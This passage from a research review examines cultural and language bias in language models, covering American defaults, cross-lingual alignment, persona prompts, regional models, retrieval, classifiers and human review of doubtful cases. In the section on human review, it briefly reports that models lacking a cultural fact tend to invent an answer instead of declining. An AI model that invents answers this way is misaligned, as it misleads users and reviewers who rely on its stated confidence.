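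Models also favour some countries within a language. In Spanish, they over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Population explains part of this. On a scale where 1 means proportionate representation, a country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher.

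The stage of training also matters. Developers first train a base model on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. In every model family compared, the instruction-trained version had more American bias than the base version, but it usually treated countries that share a language more evenly. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the increase in American bias a "cultural alignment tax". They also found that instruction-trained models list more answers per question, and that the number of answers correlated strongly with American bias (0.95).

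That correlation makes the tax harder to interpret. A response counts as American if it mentions the American answer anywhere, so a model that lists more countries will tend to score worse. One Korean response gave the dialling codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. It counts towards American bias, although Japan's code was just as unnecessary. Showing a specifically American bias would require comparing how often models add the United States with how often they add other foreign countries.

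The researchers also repeated the questions with the country named. Among the more accurate models, a larger share of the remaining errors were American answers. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias survives as models improve, but the share can rise even when the number of American answers falls. If one model makes 40 errors, 8 of them American, and a better one makes 10, 4 of them American, the share doubles from 20% to 40% while the number halves.

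The language of a question is sometimes enough to change a model's answer. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude gave the number of a German crisis line when asked in German, but no national crisis line when asked in the other five languages. Models' default assumptions are not always American. Without any hints, several of the models that Miao and colleagues tested guessed that the user was American, but models mostly answered in metric units. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found that 17 models preferred Nordic and Germanic norms when choosing between culturally different pieces of advice.

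### Does sharing knowledge across languages erase local answers?

Developers want a model that learns a fact in English to be able to state it in Korean. One way to achieve this is cross-lingual alignment, which makes a model's internal representations of the same sentence in different languages more alike. This works well for questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as how much of the body is water. But it could be harmful when the answer varies by country, for example if the model becomes more likely to give 911 as the emergency number in every language.

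Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, tested four alignment methods on Gemma 3 12B in six languages. They measured "transfer", the change in accuracy on general academic questions, and "localisation", the change on questions about everyday life in the country concerned. All four methods improved transfer and reduced localisation on average. One method, which trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, gained 1.9 points on the general questions and lost 3.4 on the local ones.

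Much of the local knowledge remained in the aligned models. Steering one of them towards local answers raised its localisation score by 1.2 points, and steering at a deeper layer raised it without lowering the general score. The most strongly aligned models never fully recovered. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural detail is lost for good, though their evidence shows only that this kind of steering could not recover it.

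The training data may also explain part of the loss. Three of the methods trained the model on English instructions and answers translated into the other languages by Google Translate. Such text teaches a model to give the answers an English speaker would give, but in Korean, whatever happens to its representations. Steering towards English, the only method without extra training, also lowered local scores, which is evidence for the trade-off. The study would be more convincing if it included a model trained on answers written by Koreans.

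### Clay pots and fallen leaves

A small audit of metaphors suggests that a model can learn a culture's images and still use them badly. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and also with no country named. They told it to avoid clichés and stereotypes. They ran each version 20 times for each of five concepts, which produced 600 metaphors, all in English.

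Of the 20 answers about death in India, 17 described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. Most of the answers about China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The model had clearly learned these images, but it used them as if people in India and China had no other ways of thinking about death.

The researchers also used embeddings to measure whether the metaphors with no country named were closer in meaning to the American ones than to those from each of the other countries. They were significantly closer to the American ones in six of 20 comparisons and further from them in two, with no clear difference in the other 12. Three of the six concerned death, where the repetition could have affected the result, because 20 near-identical sentences about pots or leaves will be far in meaning from almost anything else.

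Chang and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covers one model and no human readers. It offers modest evidence that the model defaults to Western ideas about time and death, but no evidence that it does so for family. Models may also default to bland language that avoids cultural references. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), people writing clues drew on films and stock phrases from the English-speaking world, while models tended to avoid cultural references even when the prompt invited allusion.

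### Arguments from another tradition

A model may also misjudge a text whose style of argument differs from those common in its training data. In *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani (2026) argues that some political cultures value open confrontation, while others rely more on personal testimony, moral judgement or the authority of a community. A model trained mostly on parliamentary debates and news reports may misclassify a sermon or a political poem, or mistake indirect criticism for support.

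Political terms can cause the same trouble. Zaghouani cites fieldwork among Wolof speakers in Senegal, for whom *demokaraasi* has more to do with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. The Arabic *shura* means consultation, but it has a religious and communal authority that "deliberation" lacks. If a speaker defends a decision by saying that it followed *shura*, a model might treat the statement as a description of a meeting rather than an argument.

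This could affect news grading. The generic rationale for the Farsi sanctions article included a request for verified economic data. A grader applying the same standard would mark down an honest article that relied on a respected elder's word or a witness's story. However, Zaghouani's position paper contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how often models make these mistakes.

*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models understand indirect remarks. Each model was given a picture and a remark such as "It's cold in here", which may be a request to close the window, and was asked what the speaker wanted. Most models did worse in Korean than in English, but those with Korean-specific training, such as HyperCLOVA, did about as well or slightly better in Korean. This fits the idea that the other models lacked knowledge of Korean habits of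 indirect speech. But the test has only 57 Korean and 45 English items, and they are not translations of each other, so the Korean ones may be harder.

Models also tend to use one structure when they write arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that, in one comparison, models used a compact sequence of claim, support and proposal more than three times as often as people did. The study didn't compare cultures or test whether models misread arguments built in other ways.

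### Which explanation fits which failure?

Missing knowledge best explains failures with rare idioms, especially in small open models. In MIDI's memorisation test, even the best open model recognised far fewer idioms in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, probably because it had seen less training data in those languages. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) cites similar results for cultural facts, where models were weakest on regions such as the Middle East and North Africa. Missing knowledge probably also explains failures with new coded words. For example, telling a model that a comment comes from France is unlikely to reveal whom "Suédois" refers to.

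Wrong selection better explains the failures with Iranian politeness and many everyday facts. It also explains why strong models misread literal uses of idioms, but naming the country would not help there because both meanings belong to the same language.

Neither explanation fully covers propaganda. If state media shaped much of a model's training text in a language, the model may have learned the government's version as local knowledge. Prompting it to answer as a local could then bring out more of the propaganda.

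There is only thin evidence on why models miss tone. Models judged the connotation of Egyptian idioms better when given the meaning, so missing knowledge explains part of that failure, but nobody has established what explains the rest. The measures of tone are also open to question. *Not What, But How* (2026) acknowledges that Grice's maxims, a common standard for clear and relevant conversation, reflect Western norms. A test based on them could penalize indirectness that is normal in other cultures.

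To test framing directly, researchers could give a model the sanctions article in three ways: alone, with a note that its readers are Iranian, and with a short account of how state media use sanctions as a scapegoat. If the note is enough for the model to recognize the framing, the model has already learned the narrative. If only the account helps, the model probably hasn't learned the narrative or can't retrieve it. If neither helps, it can't apply the information it was given. The test would also need accurate articles about sanctions, to measure how often the model wrongly flags them.

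## What reduces the failures?

The largest measured gains come from giving a model the facts it lacks or training it on many labelled examples of one task. Looking up articles raised a small model's score on questions about Latin American culture from 60% to 93%, and training on labelled posts raised another model's score at spotting Chinese sarcasm from 68% to 83%. Asking a model to answer as a local and using a model built for the region have both had mixed results. Sending low-confidence answers to human reviewers helps only with those answers, and a model's confidence is often high when it misses a local meaning. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies.

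### Asking the model to answer as a local

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a reader in Mexico. It takes almost no effort but, like naming the country, can only draw on what the model has already learned.

MBZUAI's *What LLMs get wrong about culture* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4o took on personas from India, Mexico and the United States. It picked out culture-specific items in English book reviews, such as "topper", an Indian word for the best student in a class. *Reading between the Lines* (Saha, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), the study itself, reports a precision of about 49% and a recall of about 65%.

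Suppose a set of reviews contains 100 passages that readers from one country find hard for cultural reasons. GPT-4o would find 65 and miss 35. Only 49% of its flags are right, so it would flag about 133 passages in all (65 ÷ 0.49), and about 68 of those would be false alarms. Someone using it as a reading aid would see slightly more wrong flags than right ones.

Some of those false alarms may be passages that do confuse readers. Only 50 people took part, eight of them from India, and they can't have marked everything that might confuse others from their country. When Saha and colleagues pooled readers from the three countries, 83% of the items GPT-4o flagged matched a passage that at least one reader had found hard, though not always for cultural reasons.

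The study can't show whether personas help, because it reports no run without one. The prompt also cast GPT-4o as a "cultural mediator" rather than as an Indian or Mexican person, and described the reader as a well-educated person who grew up in a city in the relevant country.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first with no persona and then as 21 kinds of people. Each persona was defined by one trait, such as age, religion or politics. Most personas made Mistral Medium more accurate, all of them made Qwen3 32B less accurate, and GPT-OSS 120B barely changed. Only Mistral Medium clearly improved, although the paper concludes that personas improve hate-speech classification.

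The models also had to pick out the words that justified each label. Personas made little difference to GPT-OSS's choices and mostly made the other two models' choices worse. With almost every persona, GPT-OSS still exaggerated, labeling as hateful more than half of the posts that were offensive but not hateful.

Giving a model a persona from a particular group may still help it recognise attacks on that group. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), models with a persona from a targeted minority identified hate speech more accurately than models with an outsider's persona, and a model with no persona usually fell in between. For social norms, *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) found no significant advantage in giving GPT-4 a cultural background.

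Asking a model to answer as a native speaker is also no substitute for using the language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions about personal relationships to eight models, including GPT-5.5. Each model answered in English as a "native speaker" of another language, and also in that language, and the latter answers were translated. With the personas, the models used warmer words but gave less concrete advice, and more often chose confrontation. In reply to a question about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to", GPT-5.5's Korean persona told him "we're not solving anything", while its answer in Korean expressed hope that he would not take the feedback as an attack.

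Won and Hu did not compare either answer with what Koreans advise, so we don't know which is closer. For customs, though, there is reason to try the local language first, since the larger models did far better on the Iranian politeness test in Persian.

### Models built for a region

Regional training is meant to supply missing knowledge, such as rare idioms and local imagery. The Chinese benchmark *CFMS* seems to show a clear success. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model from China, and GPT-4o judged whether each of 200 Chinese posts, each an image with a caption, contained a metaphor. InternVL had an F1 of 64.02%, compared with 55.51% for GPT-4o, a lead the paper attributes to InternVL's localised training.

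The models' pattern of answers can be calculated from the published scores. If *T* is the number of metaphors found and *E* is the total number of errors, then F1 = 2*T* ÷ (2*T* + *E*). GPT-4o's accuracy of 41.5% means 117 errors, and combining that with its F1 score gives *T* = 73. The set contains 73 metaphors, so GPT-4o found them all and its errors were all false alarms.

| | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-8B | Always answering "yes" |
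|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphors found, of 73 | 73 | about 65 | 73 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged, of 127 | 117 | about 64 | 127 |
| Accuracy | 41.5% | 63.75% | 36.5% |
| F1 | 55.51% | 64.02% | 53.48% |

GPT-4o labelled 190 of the 200 posts as metaphors. It may have been using a looser definition of metaphor rather than failing to understand the Chinese ones. People also found it hard to agree on what counted as a metaphor. In the first round of labelling, their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges, was only about 0.15. On a matching English set, GPT-4o led by 69.78% to 58.68%, but half of those posts were metaphors, so always answering "yes" would have scored 66.7%.

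The regional model had no such lead on mockery. On the main test of 420 posts, GPT-4o's F1 for sarcasm was 74.4% and InternVL's was 72.9%. When the models had to name what a sarcastic post was mocking, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83% and InternVL only 40%. A moderator needs to know the target most of all, because whether a joke is an attack on a minority depends on it.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate knowledge of a culture from command of its language. They gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and in English. Some questions were about the country concerned and others had nothing to do with any culture. For each model they calculated three gaps:

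- Language gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
- Local gap = the same difference, on questions about the country
- Knowledge gap = local gap − language gap

Ability is measured on a log-odds scale that adjusts for question difficulty. The average language gap was −0.79, so a model with an even chance of answering a general question correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of cases, so asking in the local language seems to help with local facts after adjusting for the model's weaker command of that language.

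Five of the models had extra training for one language. The last column compares their knowledge gap with the average for general models in the same language.

| Model | Language gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap | Against general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri 8B (Greek) | −0.44 | 0.39 | 0.83 | +0.32 |
| Meltemi 7B (Greek) | −0.47 | 0.48 | 0.94 | +0.44 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B (Polish) | −0.41 | 0.75 | 1.16 | +0.40 |
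| PersianMind (Persian) | −0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| AceGPT-v2 8B (Arabic) | −0.23 | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

All five adapted models had a smaller language gap than general models, but only the Greek and Polish ones had a larger knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Persian and Arabic training mainly improved the models' command of those languages. Even the Greek and Polish gains are uncertain, because every gap compares a model with itself in English, so a model that had forgotten some English would show a similar improvement. A direct test would compare each adapted model with the model it started from, on the same Greek or Polish questions.

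Other regional models have also disappointed. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, AfriqueQwen 14B's multiple-choice score fell about 25 points from 99.5% when the prompt language changed. Llama 3.3 70B was just as sensitive, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 1.1 points. Persian prompts about politeness helped Dorna, the Persian-trained version of Llama, no more than they helped Llama, and the Ukrainian model Lapa was the most accepting of Russian narratives among four related models. Training on more local text could even make models more prone to propaganda where the state controls much of that text.

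### Looking up the missing context

A retrieval system searches a collection of texts or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. This suits meanings that someone has written down, such as those of a custom, an allusion or a known code.

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) tested retrieval with 5,848 four-option questions about Latin American music, food, literature and other arts. Qwen2.5 3B, a very small model, answered 60.2% correctly on its own and 93.4% with retrieved passages. These results are close to the best case, because each question came from a Wikipedia article in the collection, so the search only had to find an answer that was there. The researchers also warn that Wikipedia covers documented culture better than culture passed on by word of mouth.

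Retrieval also makes every prompt longer. The passages averaged 2,814 tokens per question. A version that instead supplied short facts extracted from the articles needed 875 tokens and still scored 89.7%. Extracting the facts had a one-off cost of about €72.

*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues at Google, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions about everyday life in ten countries. The model answered on its own, with a purpose-built collection of cultural facts, or with web search. On its own, it chose Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team over "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club. Web search corrected this answer and raised accuracy on Ethiopian questions from 60.3% to 74.2%. With the collection, accuracy reached at most 62.9%, partly because the collection had too few relevant facts.

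Search made Gemini's answers worse in another test, which asked it to guess a person's nationality from a trait such as being "a fighter". The right answer was that nobody can tell, but Gemini chose the stereotype considerably more often with search than without it. Neither kind of retrieval significantly changed how culturally informed its stories seemed to local raters, nine from each country. This was partly because search sometimes led Gemini to summarise the topic instead of telling a story.

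*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) had more success with stories. Adding chains of related cultural facts raised human ratings of the cultural relevance of Llama models' English stories by an average of 1.4 points across three countries. The facts were extracted from language models, so some of the gain may come from repeating information a model had already learned. Results for stories in local languages varied more.

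A glossary is the obvious resource for interpreting coded words. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) gave models definitions of slang from Reddit communities, but the models still had to determine whether each comment used a word in its slang sense, and the researchers needed a separate cleaning step to improve precision. Similarly, a model given a glossary entry for "Suédois" would still have to determine which posts are about people from Sweden.

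Adding detail to a prompt can make the results worse. *Cracking the Code* (2025) found that models detected implicit hate better when the prompt gave only the names of the types of code, or only samples, than when it combined the two or added explanations. With the fuller prompts, models more often labelled neutral remarks about sensitive groups as hateful.

Tests of retrieved examples need a random example as a control, because any example may help. On *CFMS*, one random example raised GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying sarcasm from 70.2% to 76.4%, and one chosen for its similarity raised it to 77.6%, so most of the gain came from having any example. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a random example added only half a point and a similar one added six. A bank of expert-corrected examples would need the same control.

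### Training for one task

A small classifier can learn to sort texts into fixed categories with little compute, though it can't explain a proverb. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) tested this on check-worthy claims, meaning statements important enough for a fact-checker to examine, such as "The COVID-19 vaccine alters your DNA" but not "I feel much better after getting vaccinated." Two small classifiers trained on 86,000 examples in 16 languages reached 92% accuracy. The best of 15 language models, Nemotron-4 340B, reached 79% when given only an instruction. In four languages absent from the training data, the classifiers scored 81% and 87%.

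The way the team built the dataset probably inflated the classifiers' scores. All the formal texts labelled "not check-worthy" came from Wikipedia, while the check-worthy ones came from fact-checking articles, so a classifier could learn to recognise the source. In 11 of the 16 languages, the team had no informal posts labelled "not check-worthy" and used translated English ones. The classifiers did best in three of those languages (96–98% in Portuguese, French and German) and worst in Arabic (80–81%), which had plenty of original posts with both labels, so they may have partly learned to detect translation. The language models could not have learned such shortcuts, and most of them were from 2024.

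The classifiers also tended to miss informal claims that were implicit or sarcastic, so they work better on recurring, openly stated claims than on irony or hints.

*When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap when models had to choose among seven verdicts on a claim, from "true" to "false". XLM-R, a small classifier, had a macro-F1 of 57.7%, while the best of three open language models had 16.9%, even after training on the same data. A score of 16.9% is not far above guessing, which suggests a problem with the training method as well as the models. XLM-R's score fell to 47.6% on claims from unfamiliar fact-checking sites and 43.2% on claims in 12 new languages, so a classifier needs new labels when its sources change.

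*CFMS* provides the best evidence that training can help with tone. After training on about 2,000 labelled posts, InternVL's accuracy at identifying sarcasm rose from 68.5% to 83.3%. Its accuracy at naming the target of the sarcasm rose from 40% to 53%, still well below that of GPT-4o without this training.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Many systems could let a model handle the texts on which its confidence is high and send the rest to a human reviewer. This works for meanings the model partly recognises, but not for a coded word such as "Suédois", because a model that misses the code has no reason to report low confidence. Poulenard and colleagues note that when models lack a cultural fact, they tend to make something up instead of declining to answer.

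Having people review only the articles a model is unsure about can miss most of its errors. Suppose a model grades 1,000 articles and gets 60 wrong. It is unsure about 100 articles, which include 20 of the errors, and sure about the other 900, which include 40. Even if reviewers caught every error in the 100 doubtful articles, two-thirds of the errors would remain.

Suppose the reviewers also read 90 of the 900 confident cases, chosen at random. They would find only about four errors to fix, but they could estimate the hidden error rate at 4.4%, with a margin from about 1% to 11%. The errors would also show what kind of meaning the model is missing. If three of the four involve the same coded word, the team can search all 900 articles for it.

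Reviewers need the local knowledge the model lacks, or they will approve its mistakes. They should also grade each article before seeing the model's answer, since a fluent rationale is easy to accept.

Another proposal is that models should recognise when a culture is unfamiliar, then ask questions or explain their uncertainty. According to MBZUAI, three researchers who worked on the book-review study argue for this in a position paper. It would help with referral if it worked, but it has not been tested.

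Human review is affordable for a sample but expensive for every article. Saha and colleagues paid participants £7.50 to £8 to read 12 short reviews, which took about 30 to 40 minutes, or roughly 65p per reading. At that rate, having three people read each of the 190 articles in the example would cost about £370 for every 1,000 articles the model grades. Journalists or specialists in a region's politics would charge more than online participants reading book reviews, and news articles take longer to read.

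Three readers may also be too few to represent their country. In the book-review study, people from the same country rarely agreed on which passages were culturally difficult (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 in India and Mexico and 0.11 in the United States). Part of that disagreement comes from noisy labelling, but a different panel would have marked different passages.

The risk grows if the panel's decisions become training data or examples for later prompts. The model could then apply the judgement of three educated city-dwellers to thousands of texts as the "Indian view", with no record of whose judgement it was. Personas have the same weakness, because "answer as an Iranian" doesn't specify which Iranian. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Mistral's personas agreed least when they differed in politics.
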